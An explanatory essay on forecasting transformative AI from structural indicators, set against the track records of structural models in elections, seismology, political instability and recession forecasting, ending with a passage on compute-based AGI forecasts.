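# Forecasting transformative AI from structural indicators rather than trends

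## What a structural forecast is and why it discounts short-term signals

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the economy, and how likely that is by a given date. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work as well as people. Governments and investors act on these estimates, which differ by decades, partly because forecasters use quite different methods.

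A structural forecast of transformative AI infers its arrival date from underlying conditions that change slowly. A structural indicator is a measurable condition of this kind that theory or past cases link to the outcome, such as the computing power a task requires or capital's share of national income. A structural model is the rule or set of equations that turns such indicators into a forecast. An example outside AI is the Keys to the White House, a checklist for forecasting American presidential elections. Structural forecasters give little weight to short-term signals, which are recent, fast-changing information such as an opinion poll, the release of a new AI model or a record score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). Two other methods are trend extrapolation, which extends a quantity's own past path into the future, and expert elicitation, which collects probabilities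 and dates from specialists and practised forecasters.

### One milestone, forecast three ways

The quickest way to date human-level AI is to ask the people who work on it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate put a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", machines that outperform people at every task, at 2047. A similar survey one year earlier had given 2060. Both figures come from Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of its text, and the human authors directed and checked it.)

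A structural forecast starts from what transformative AI would require. The best-known model of this type, biological anchors, uses the computation in a human brain to estimate how much a human-level system would need, then estimates the year in which a developer could afford it. In 2020, the model's median estimate was around 2050.

Trend extrapolation needs a series of measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half of the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and in December 2025 METR put it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Three more doublings would bring it to forty hours, a working week, by about the autumn of 2027. Sarma and colleagues note signs of a faster pace, which could bring week-long tasks forward to late 2026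 or early 2027. But the trend doesn't determine which horizon counts as "human-level", so the forecaster has to judge. If the forecaster chooses a working year of 2,000 hours, the same seven-month doubling gives the end of 2030.

These dates do not all refer to exactly the same thing, so the gaps between them only partly reflect disagreement. The methods differ more clearly in how their dates respond to news. Survey respondents may answer differently in the month after an impressive release. A new measurement far above the old trend line changes the extrapolation at once. The structural date should change only when someone revises the estimate of what the milestone requires, or of how fast the means to meet it are growing.

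Most AI forecasting models combine structural and trend-based methods. In biological anchors, the estimate of the computing requirement is structural, but the forecast year depends on extending past trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, therefore groups it with methods that project trends forward. Surveys are mixed too, since respondents may extrapolate a trend before naming a year. It makes more sense to treat being structural as a matter of degree, and a fair test is how far a forecast's date would move after a striking demonstration that left the underlying conditions unchanged.

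### What the date refers to

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters sometimes quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world and AGI by what a system can do, a system could qualify as AGI long before anyone observed effects that large.

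Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages at which a forecaster can date a milestone. A capability exists when the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms and individuals use the capability in common products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects show in productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are dating different stages.

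The intervals between stages have been long in the past. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The interval for AI may be shorter, because software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But opening a chatbot account is a smaller change than reorganising a factory around the technology.

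A method may suit one stage and be nearly useless at another. A model of computing requirements can help estimate when a capability could exist, but not how long hospitals or law firms will take to adopt it. Macroeconomic tests, such as those of the economist William Nordhaus, test for transformation and could miss a capability that a company had not yet released. Surveys can cover any stage, but respondents do not reliably distinguish between the stages. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the median for high-level machine intelligence. Some of that gap may reflect a real belief that adoption will be slow, but it is hard to believe that all of it does, because machines already outperform people at every task in the earlier milestone. Sarma and colleagues also attribute the gap partly to how the question was asked.

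### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written conditions that let everyone agree whether an event has happened. "AI as important as the Industrial Revolution" has none until someone adds a statistic and a threshold, which changes what is being forecast. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which pools predictions from many users, must choose conditions that an outsider can verify. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these narrower targets make the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

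For a set of yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25, a useful baseline for judging whether a forecaster knows anything.

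A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance occur, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires many resolved questions. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. For example, someone who gave every Democratic presidential candidate a 50 percent chance of winning might be well calibrated over a century without helping anyone predict a particular election.

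Structural models also need out-of-sample tests, because an analyst with a dozen past elections and a free choice of economic variables can find a formula that fits all twelve only by chance. These tests check the model on cases not used to build it, ideally ones that happened after the model was published.

For long-range AI forecasts almost none of this is available, because the dates lie ahead. The surveys' move from 2060 to 2047 shows that forecasters changed their minds, but we can't yet tell whether they were wrong before or are wrong now. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models have all moved to earlier dates, and argue that this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal. This seems to slightly overstate the methods' independence, since survey respondents and prediction market users see the same model releases, and many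 of them will have read the same computing-power models.

### The election puzzle

American presidential elections, whose outcomes come on a fixed schedule, offer an unusually clear case for discounting recent news. *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls So Variable* (1993), by the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Gary King, is the classic statement of the theory and draws on more than 67,000 responses to 49 polls from the 1988 campaign. Michael Dukakis led George Bush by 17 percentage points at one point in that campaign but lost by 8. Yet political scientists could predict the result to within a few points, months ahead, from "fundamentals" such as economic conditions, party loyalty and the candidates' ideological positions.

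A companion chapter by Gelman and King, in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, compares structural forecasts with polls. The forecasts for 1984 and 1988 come from a model Steven Rosenstone published in 1983. Gelman and King made the 1992 forecast themselves in early October, using only what was known by early September, and presented it in public lectures before the election.

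| Election | Error of the structural forecast | Average error of national polls |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 1988 | 0.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 1992 | 0.3 points | 2.8 points in early September, 5.4 in mid-October |

The errors are in the Democratic share of the two-party vote. In 1992, the more recent polls were less accurate. These are true out-of-sample tests, but there are only three, and the comparison makes structural models look somewhat better than they are because Rosenstone's was among the most successful of its kind. Gelman and King acknowledge that other academic forecasts for 1992 varied a good deal in quality. In the electoral college, a small error in a state can flip all of its votes. Rosenstone's 1988 forecast was off by 82 electoral votes, while media forecasters missed by 131 on average.

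Gelman and King spend much of their work ruling out explanations for why polls swing so much before a predictable result. Sampling error is about 4 points, too small to explain swings of 10 or 20. Question wording had a large effect on how many people said they were undecided (about 15 percent in one survey, 60 in another from around the same time) but hardly any on the split between the candidates. The undecided share also moved together among Republicans and Democrats. If Republicans were going quiet during the Democratic convention, it should have risen among Republicans as it fell among Democrats. Luck doesn't explain the forecasts' success very well either, since several different statistical models had done respectably in many election years.

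The conventions are also evidence against the idea that poll respondents reason carefully about what they do not yet know. From 1964 to 1992, support for the Republican candidate rose after every Republican convention and fell after all but one of the Democratic ones. Conventions contain few surprises, so voters who properly accounted for coming information would have adjusted beforehand, and there would be no predictable bounce.

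Gelman and King's explanation is that people vote according to "enlightened preferences", the choices they would make if they knew where the candidates stood and how those positions affected their own interests. Early in a campaign most people lack this knowledge and have little reason to gather it, but they answer pollsters anyway, using whatever information they have. By election day they have learned enough. Between July and October 1988, the share of the public who saw Dukakis as a liberal rose from 35 to 51 percent, which was closer to the truth. So the campaign matters a great deal because voters learn from it, though any single week of it matters little. Gelman and King call the hypothesis tentative. They had no direct measure of what voters knew, and they concede that they have more evidence against the alternatives than for their own view.

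Later work put the idea in a form that applies to other subjects. If support for a candidate follows a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall from its current level, then today's poll is the best available guide to the result. If support is mean-reverting, it drifts back towards a level set by the fundamentals, and a forecaster should expect a large lead to shrink. Washington Monthly's *A non random walk down campaign street* (2012) argues on this point against the polling analyst Nate Silver, who had written in 2010 that a random walk was the most robust assumption for races with plenty of polling. Using individual poll responses from recent presidential elections, Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011) found that fundamentals predicted voting intentions increasingly well as the campaign went on, which is the pattern mean reversion implies.

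Gelman and King expect fundamentals to predict poorly in primaries, where candidates of one party hold similar positions on the main issues, in obscure contests where voters learn little, and in campaigns where one side has far more money. A structural forecast of a presidential election works because the effects of two well-funded campaigns roughly cancel out.

### A slow state seen through noisy signals

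The simplest formal version of the problem has two equations. Let x be the true state of something in year t, and y the signal that forecasters observe:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + wₜ, where the drift w has variance q

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ, where the noise v has variance r

The standard solution is the Kalman filter, a rule for updating an estimate as each signal arrives. In the notation of the textbook section *The Kalman Filter*, simplified to this case, the forecaster moves the old estimate towards the new signal by a fraction K = P/(P + r), where P is the variance of the forecaster's error just before the signal comes in. The update cuts that variance to (1 − K)P, and the next year's drift adds q. After enough years the two effects balance, so that P = (1 − K)P + q. Substituting for K gives P² − qP − qr = 0, and the positive solution is

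P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

With the noise variance r set at 1, a state that barely moves (q = 0.01) gives a P of about 0.105, and the right weight on a new signal is about 0.10. If the yearly change in the state has the same variance as the noise (q = 1), P is about 1.62 and the weight is about 0.62. A signal ten units above the current estimate should therefore raise it by about one unit in the slow case and six in the fast one. The last ten years of signals account for 63 percent of the estimate in the slow case, while the last two account for 85 percent in the fast one. Sabatini (2026) explains in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?* that with no drift the filter becomes the plain average of every signal so far. Allowing for more drift makes the filter respond faster but also makes it more sensitive to noise.

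If a forecaster reacts to a slow-moving state as if it were fast, the average squared error is nearly five times the best achievable. Treating a fast-moving state as slow makes the error more than seven times the best achievable. A forecaster therefore has to justify heavy discounting from the ratio of drift to noise rather than assume it is a safe default.

It fails most plainly when the state speeds up. If x starts to climb by a fixed amount each year, a forecaster who keeps the weight at 0.10 ends up with an estimate that lags the truth by about nine and a half years. At a weight of 0.62, the lag is about seven months. A model can also go wrong by leaving out a cause that happened to be constant in the past. The president seeking re-election in 1992 had the lowest public approval of any since Truman in 1948, and election models that ignored approval did especially badly, as Gelman and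 King note in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls So Variable*. A model of AI progress could go wrong in the same way by counting chips but leaving out better algorithms, or by taking the pace of research as given when AI systems have begun to do some of the research.

When a forecaster gives recent progress the right weight, surprises fall above and below expectation about equally often, and six in a row on a side chosen in advance should happen about once in 64 tries. A long run on one side is therefore a warning sign. Most revisions to AGI dates have been toward earlier years. Metaculus users moved their median from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the surveys and computing-power models also moved earlier. These revisions are not independent, and individual forecasters do sometimes move their dates later. Still, such a lopsided record suggests that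 many forecasters gave recent progress too little weight or used models that left out a cause.

Polls deserve scepticism partly because they are noisy and partly because a real shift in opinion can fade, but the second reason may not apply to AI. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) describes polls as a snapshot rather than a forecast, so even a perfectly accurate early poll will look biased if preferences later change. In the equations, mean reversion means multiplying last year's deviation by some number θ below 1. With θ = 0.8, only a third of today's shift remains after five years, so a long-range forecaster can nearly ignore it. With θ = 1, a shift is permanent and matters as much for a forecast twenty years out as for next year's. Excitement about AI may well revert, but capability mostly does not, because once developers know how to build a system that can do something,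 they rarely lose the ability. A benchmark record can mislead by measuring the wrong thing, but it will not fade like a convention bounce, so noise is the only reason to discount it.

### Forecasting from underlying facts

Another argument for structural forecasting is that some developments give no visible warning. Holden Karnofsky makes it in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, part of a series of posts on when AI might automate science and technology. He observes that no quantity called "transformativeness" rises a little each year, so there is no curve to extend. He compares this to heating water. Water at 150° Fahrenheit shows no bubbles, but someone who knows that it was 70° a while ago and that water boils at 212° can predict the bubbles quite well.

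His other cases are less tidy and more persuasive. In January 2020, hospitals were not overflowing, but the growth in COVID-19 case counts was already reason for alarm. Climate scientists project much more warming than recent temperatures alone would suggest, because they work from emissions. These forecasts are hybrids too, because in each case the forecaster extends a trend in an underlying quantity and then uses theory to predict what will happen when it gets high enough.

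Karnofsky doubts that anyone can define the vertical axis of a chart of AI capabilities without fierce dispute among experts. Machines played chess better than any human long before they could reliably tell photos of dogs from photos of cats. If AI advanced through the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, it might show no talent for science until very near the end. He also thinks progress could be confusing to forecast if systems could first do whatever a person does in one second, then in ten. METR's time horizon is meant to measure something close to this progression. It has risen with some regularity, which weakens his objection, although Sarma and colleagues consider the relation between such measures and general intelligence unclear.

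Using this and other methods, Karnofsky estimated that transformative AI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50 percent chance by 2060 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. He acknowledged that election forecasters have hundreds of polls, a fixed date and a record of how well polls predict results, while he had none of these.

The weakest part of a structural forecast of transformative AI is its estimate of the threshold. People know that water boils at 212°F because they have boiled it many times, and in early 2020 doctors already knew roughly how infections turn into hospital admissions, but no one has watched a civilisation reach transformative AI. Forecasters usually use the brain's computing power as a stand-in for the threshold. Estimates of that power differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues point out that modellers assume the step from brain-equivalent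 computing power to AGI without having demonstrated it. Karnofsky's argument does establish that a lack of short-term signs is poor evidence that transformative AI is far off. To predict a date, however, a forecaster needs to know both the current level of the structural indicator and the level at which transformative AI would arrive, and the current level is much better known.

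## The record of structural models outside AI

Forecasters in politics, seismology and economics have used structural models to make predictions for dates that have now passed. Their results are mixed, and several apparent successes are partly due to a short record or a flexible scoring rule.

### The Keys to the White House

The historian Allan Lichtman and the Russian geophysicist Vladimir Keilis-Borok devised the Keys to the White House while both were visiting scholars at the California Institute of Technology. Keilis-Borok had spent years searching earthquake catalogues for patterns that come before large shocks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Seismologist tried to predict quakes*, he proposed using the same methods on presidential elections, and they suited Lichtman's theory of political stability and upheaval. The Keys treat a defeat for the party holding the White House as the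 equivalent of an earthquake. In *Pattern recognition applied to presidential elections in the United States, 1860-1980*, Lichtman and Keilis-Borok (1981) argued that a few "common sense" parameters describe the results of all the elections in that period.

They chose the model's parameters by searching through nearly 200 yes-or-no questions, according to INFORMS's *The 13 Keys to the White House* (2008). For each question, the algorithm compared how often the answer was "yes" in years when the incumbent party won and in years when it lost, and it kept the questions with the largest gaps. Flinn, who was working with Keilis-Borok on earthquakes at the time, describes the remaining steps in *Quantative Prediction of Presidential Elections* (1984). The model counts how many of an election's answers depart from the pattern typical of an incumbent victory, giving every question the same weight.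 It then compares this count with the highest count at which an incumbent party had won and the lowest at which one had lost.

The 1981 version had 12 questions. The current one has 13 statements, and each counts in the incumbent party's favour if true:

- The party gained House seats at the midterm elections, its nominee faced no serious contest, its candidate is the sitting president, and there is no significant third party.
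- The economy is not in recession during the campaign, and growth per head over the term at least matches the average of the previous two terms.
- The administration made a major change in national policy, had a major foreign or military success, and avoided a major foreign or military failure, a major scandal and sustained social unrest.
- The party's candidate is charismatic or a national hero, and the challenger is neither.

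If six or more statements are false, Lichtman's model predicts that the incumbent party will lose. Lichtman argues that voters judge how well the party in power has governed and pay little attention to the campaign. Gelman and King, by contrast, think voters need the campaign to learn what the fundamentals are.

| Election | False keys | Party favoured by the keys | Popular vote | Presidency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
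| 1984 | 2 | Republican | Republican | Republican |
| 1988 | 3 | Republican | Republican | Republican |
| 1992 | 6 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| 1996 | 5 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2000 | 5 | Democratic | Democratic | Republican |
| 2004 | 4 | Republican | Republican | Republican |
| 2008 | 9 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2012 | 3 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
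| 2016 | 6 | Republican | Democratic | Republican |
| 2020 | 7 | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic |
| 2024 | 4 | Democratic | Republican | Republican |

Lichtman made the counts of false keys himself. PollyVote's *Keys to the White House*, from a project that compares election forecasts, credits him with nine correct calls out of ten through 2020, treating 2000 as the miss. American University's *Harris or Trump?* (2024) reported his September 2024 prediction that Kamala Harris would win, with eight keys true, three false and two still open. She lost both the popular vote and the Electoral College, bringing his record to nine out of eleven.

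A count based on the popular vote also gives nine out of eleven, with the miss in 2016 instead of 2000. Lichtman can claim ten only by changing what the keys predict between those two elections. After Al Gore won the popular vote in 2000 but lost the presidency, Lichtman said that the keys forecast the popular vote. His earlier writing supports this. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* (2024), an investigation by two election modellers, found the same statement in the 1990 and 1996 editions of his book. But in 2016 the keys favoured Donald Trump, who won the presidency and lost the popular vote by about two points. Lichtman says that by then he was forecasting only the winner of the presidency, but the written record favours his critics. The economist Gary Smith, in Mind Matters' *P-Hacking*, quotes him writing in October 2016 that the keys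 predict the popular vote, and The Postrider found the same claim in the edition of his book published for that election.

The coding of the keys also changed around the 2016 vote. Days beforehand, according to American University's *Presidential Predictions*, Lichtman attached two qualifications to his forecast. The third-party key could flip if the Libertarian Gary Johnson fell below 5 percent, and Trump was so unusual a candidate that he might break the historical pattern. Johnson did fall below 5 percent, so INFORMS (2020) concluded that the old version of the model had been right about the popular vote, because only five keys were false. Lichtman's published table still shows six, because he now counts Bernie Sanders's challenge to Hillary Clinton as a serious contest, a question he had left open before the election. He could have settled that key in the summer, since his rule treats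 a contest as serious unless the nominee wins two-thirds of the delegates, and Sanders had won about 40 percent.

Coin tosses would get at least nine out of eleven elections right about 3 percent of the time. This comparison makes the keys look better than they should, because some elections are easy to call. Gelman, Hullman, Wlezien and Morris (2023), whom PollyVote quotes, argue that landslides such as 1984 provide almost no information about a model and that a correct call in a near-tie such as 2000 deserves no more credit than a correct coin toss. Ronald Reagan won by 18 points in 1984, Barack Obama won by seven in 2008, and Bill Clinton led the polls by about 16 points when Lichtman called 1996 for him. Without those three elections, the keys were right in six out of eight, and coin tosses would do at least that well 14 percent of the time. Smith points out that polls also picked nine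 of the ten winners from 1984 to 2020.

The better argument for the keys is that Lichtman made some of his calls so early. He predicted George H. W. Bush's victory in the spring of 1988, when Bush was trailing Michael Dukakis by double digits. In *The Keys to Election 2004*, he dates his first call for George W. Bush to April 2003, a year and a half before the vote. Polls are of little use that far ahead. PollyVote also describes a version by Armstrong and Cuzán (2006) that predicts the incumbent party's share of the vote from the number of true keys, with an average error of roughly two points. Predicting vote share is more informative than only picking the winner, because a forecaster can score the size of each error.

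Still, many of the calls depended on judgement. Four of the eleven elections had five or six false keys, so recoding a single key could have reversed the prediction. For example, the recession had ended in March 1991, but Lichtman marked the recession key false for the 1992 election because most voters believed the economy was still in recession. On a strict reading, only five keys would have been false, and the model would have wrongly predicted that Bush would win. Lichtman gave Obama the charisma key in 2008 but withheld it in 2012. The Postrider considers only four of the keys objective, and has doubts even about the recession key.

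### How a search can find patterns in noise

The risk of fitting a few past cases by luck, which statisticians call overfitting, grows with the number of indicators a forecaster tests. Suppose a question has nothing to do with elections, so that its answer in each year is as good as a coin toss. The probability that it points to the winner in at least 22 of the 31 elections from 1860 to 1980 is

P(X ≥ 22) = Σ C(31, k) / 2³¹, summed from k = 22 to 31, ≈ 0.015

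About three questions out of 200 would therefore reach 22 matches by chance, or about six if the analyst can also reverse the wording of questions that usually point to the loser.

Combining meaningless questions makes their fit look much better. The best 13 of 200 would each match about 21 of the 31 elections, on average. A majority vote among those 13 would match about 28, yet it would predict the next election no better than a coin flip. The keys match all 31 popular-vote winners, but Lichtman fitted them to those elections, so the perfect score is weak evidence that they work.

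The individual keys vary by this standard. In Lichtman's coding, only five of the 13 keys match at least 22 of the 31 results on their own. The key on nomination contests matches 28, and the chance that at least one of 200 meaningless questions would match that many is about one in 2,000. The recession key matches 25, and the equivalent chance is about one in 12. Those two keys probably reflect something real, although Lichtman coded the older elections knowing who had won. Several of the others would be hard to tell from noise. The charismatic-incumbent key, for example, matches 18, the same number as a rule that always picks the incumbent party.

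Lichtman and Keilis-Borok tried to guard against this. Flinn reports that they predicted each election from the ones before it and got all of them right except 1908, which they got wrong, and 1912, which gave no clear answer. But they had picked the questions after seeing every result, so the test was less strict than it appears. The later revision of the keys raises the same problem. Nine correct calls since 1984 is still better than meaningless keys would probably produce, so the record is most consistent with a model that has some skill, though far less than its fit to the past suggests.

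### Earthquakes

Keilis-Borok's earthquake work had firmer rules and a stricter test. His algorithm M8 declares an alarm, normally lasting five years, for a large circle on the map when smaller earthquakes inside it become unusually frequent and clustered. Seismologists published the full procedure and then tested it on future earthquakes. One reason was that hindsight easily improves the results of predictions made after the event, as Healy, Kossobokov and Dewey (1992) warned in *A test to evaluate the earthquake prediction algorithm, M8*.

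M8, an earthquake prediction algorithm, did worse in a forward test than in retrospect. Applied retrospectively to the years from 1985 to mid-1991, it would have predicted eight of ten strong earthquakes in the test area. Random alarms would do as well in only 2.87 percent of trials. *Testing an earthquake prediction algorithm* (Kossobokov, Healy and Dewey, 1997) reported that M8 predicted five of nine in the first four years of the forward test. Random alarms would do as well 53 percent of the time.

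The M8 algorithm did better with the largest earthquakes. *Testing earthquake prediction algorithms* (Kossobokov, 1999) describes predictions made in advance for earthquakes around the Pacific from 1992 to 1997. All five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above fell inside M8 alarms, which covered 36 percent of the monitored space and time. Random alarms of that extent would catch all five about 0.6 percent of the time. A second algorithm narrowed the alarms to 18 percent and caught four. For earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and above, M8 caught ten of 19 with alarms covering 40 percent. The paper gives this result a significance level of 81 percent, below the 95 percent scientists usually require.

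Those percentages depend on how the analyst measures an alarm's size. A quiet stretch of ocean floor should count for less than an active fault, so seismologists weight each area by its expected rate of large earthquakes. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, use the measure

H = 1 − (n + τ)

where n is the share of earthquakes the algorithm missed and τ is the weighted share of space and time under alarm. Random alarms score 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. M8's results for 1992 to 1997 give 0.64. Narrowing the alarms gives 0.62, since the gain in precision is slightly smaller than the loss from the missed earthquake.

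Large earthquakes are too rare to supply good weights. Marzocchi and colleagues (2003) argued that M8's developers had underestimated τ and so overstated the algorithm's skill. Molchan and Romashkova, who work at the institute Keilis-Borok founded, reply that this criticism relied on 238 past earthquakes, fewer than four per circle-sized area, and that such a small sample could shift the score of a random strategy by more than 30 percentage points. They prefer weights from smaller, more numerous earthquakes, but acknowledge that the ratio of small to large earthquakes differs between regions. Correcting for this can change the relative weight of two areas by a factor of 3 to 5.5. They also report that M8 predicted more than half of the magnitude 8 earthquakes in its area between 1985 and 2009. M8 probably has some skill at predicting the largest earthquakes, but each alarm covers a circle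 more than 1,300 kilometres across, so it is of little use for deciding when to evacuate a city.

Keilis-Borok's team later tried for shorter and more precise warnings with a method called Reverse Tracing of Precursors. *Short-Term Earthquake Prediction by Reverse Analysis of Lithosphere Dynamics* claims two successes in 2003, one in Japan seven months ahead and one in central California six months ahead. The team then predicted that an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more would strike the Southern California desert by 5 September 2004. A state council of scientists called the work legitimate research but noted that nobody had substantiated its physical basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Strong Quake Predicted to Hit Desert by Sept. 5* (2004). The date passed without the earthquake, as Lee (2004) reported in *Predicted California quake never occurs*.

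The team had put the chance at 50 percent, about five times the normal rate, according to the Daily Bruin (2004), the student newspaper that carried his article. A single failure at those odds proves little, so the whole series of alarms is a better test. Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, scored the series against a simple model of normal earthquake rates. The method showed significant skill when they included the two successes of 2003 but was marginally unsuccessful without them. They doubted that the team had rigorously specified those two predictions before the earthquakes.

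A simpler structural forecast failed at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, roughly every 22 years. In 1985 Bakun and Lindh predicted another within five years of 1988, and a national council endorsed the forecast, according to the California seismic network CISN, but the earthquake did not come until 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that it also differed in character from the one predicted, and that people could have expected it from a model with no cycle.

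### Political instability

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, forecast in a 2010 letter to *Nature* that political instability would grow in the United States and Western Europe over the following decade. He pointed to stagnant wages, rising inequality, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and growing public debt. He also relied partly on a cycle, noting that American instability had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020.

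The model behind the forecast multiplies three quantities to give an index of political stress:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is the potential for mass mobilisation, which rises as wages fall behind and the share of young people in cities grows. EMP measures competition among elites for a limited number of positions, and SFD combines public debt with distrust of the government. The model multiplies the three, so a 26 percent rise in each doubles the index.

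Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020). They used an international archive of political events and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries. Turchin deserves credit for publishing the direction and the decade in advance, when few others were making such a forecast.

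It is less clear how much the success supports the model. The letter gave no threshold for instability and no probability, so a modest rise might also have counted as a success. The forecaster helped choose the measure ten years later, and the archive draws heavily on newspaper reports, which may reflect media attention as well as unrest. The countries also shared a financial crisis and the spread of social media, so they are not independent tests. The three earlier peaks support a cycle less strongly than the six earthquakes at Parkfield did.

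The sociologist Jack Goldstone, who had devised an earlier version of Turchin's index, used far more cases in a separate project. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), which he wrote with colleagues, covers the onset of civil wars and collapses of democracy worldwide from 1955 to 2003. It compares each country two years before its crisis with randomly chosen countries that stayed stable. The final model uses only four inputs: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against minorities. It separated the unstable countries from the stable ones with more than 80 percent accuracy. Regime type mattered most, and partial democracies split into hostile factions were at especially high risk.

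With more than a hundred onsets, Goldstone and colleagues were much less likely to mistake chance patterns for real ones. A question with no bearing on the outcome matches 71 percent of 31 cases about once in 70 tries, but 71 percent of a hundred cases less than once in 50,000. They also tested the model on the years from 1995 to 2004, which they had held back.

Because crises are rare, a model with 80 percent accuracy still produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 countries observed for a year are heading for a crisis. A model that correctly classifies 80 percent of both groups will flag 16 of those 20, along with 196 of the 980 stable countries, so only about one warning in 13 is correct. That is accurate enough for deciding which countries to watch, but not for predicting a crisis in any one of them.

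The model's accuracy also declined. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues found in *The Future Is a Moving Target* (2020) that it performed best in the years its developers had used for validation, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. The causes of instability had apparently changed, and a test on one held-back decade could not reveal that.

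### The yield curve

Economists use an inverted yield curve as a simple warning sign of American recessions. Investors normally earn a higher yield for lending to the government for ten years than for three months. The curve is inverted when the three-month yield is higher, usually because the central bank is keeping interest rates high to slow the economy and investors expect it to cut them later. The yield curve is a leading indicator, a measure that moves before the event. It changes daily, unlike slow structural indicators, but forecasters use it much as they use structural models, to look past good current news.

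The Federal Reserve Bank of New York turns the gap into a probability of recession twelve months ahead:

P = Φ(−0.533 − 0.633s)

Here, s is the ten-year yield minus the three-month yield, in percentage points, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. When the two yields are equal, the probability is 30 percent, and a gap of −1.7 points raises it to about 71 percent.

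The yield curve had inverted before all eight American recessions from 1969 to 2020. The last case makes the record look better than it is, because the curve inverted in 2019 and bond investors could not have foreseen the pandemic that caused the recession. The curve inverted again in 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years, depending on which yields one compares. In May 2023 the New York Fed's model put the chance of a recession in May 2024 at 71 percent. No recession came, and the economy grew by more than 2 percent in both 2023 and 2024.

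The false alarm weakens the popular belief that an inverted curve means a recession is coming, though one miss at 71 percent does not refute the model. To explain the miss, economists have suggested that many households and firms had fixed their borrowing costs at low rates before 2022, which weakened the effect of higher rates, and that the central bank's large bond holdings may have pushed down long-term yields. If so, the relationship between the curve and recessions had changed. The evidence was also weaker than it looked, because the long run of monthly data contained only eight recessions.

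### When structural models work

Having many past cases helps analysts build a model and test whether it works. If a naive forecaster could predict 65 percent of elections correctly, an analyst would need about 55 elections to show reliably that a model with 80 percent accuracy was better. Fifty-five presidential elections would take more than two centuries. Goldstone and colleagues could collect enough cases because they studied the whole world. But a large sample only describes the period it comes from, and their model became less accurate when conditions changed.

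Fixed coding rules also make failures easier to see. M8 and the yield-curve model follow published formulas, so anyone could tell when they failed. Lichtman, however, could decide which candidates were charismatic, and Turchin could help choose the measure of unrest after the decade was nearly over. This flexibility probably helps explain why their forecasts have some of the best records by their own accounts. Such a record deserves less weight unless someone other than the forecaster coded the indicators before the result was known.

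Timing has been the hardest thing for structural models to predict. The Keys don't have to predict it, because the law sets election dates and the model only picks the winner. M8 can identify regions at higher risk, and Goldstone's model can identify countries at higher risk, but only with long forecast windows or many false alarms. The Parkfield forecast got the place and roughly the magnitude right, but its timing was off by more than a decade. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive also have to predict timing, and there are no earlier arrivals to learn from. The spread of AI through the economy should be easier to forecast if AI spreads for reasons similar to those of earlier technologies, which economists can study.

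## Models that date AGI by the computing power it needs

There are no past arrivals of human-level AI to learn from, so some modellers start from computing power, which they can measure. They estimate how much computation a developer would need to create AGI, project how much developers will be able to afford in each future year, and find the first year in which developers can afford enough. They usually count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic in a computer.

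The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in 1988. He compared the brain's operations per second with the speed of computers and arrived at 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used much the same reasoning around 2000, and each predicted the late 2020s. Only Moravec's first date has passed, and it was wrong. The dates from Kurzweil and Legg are close to many current forecasts, which is impressive for their time but doesn't show that they are right.

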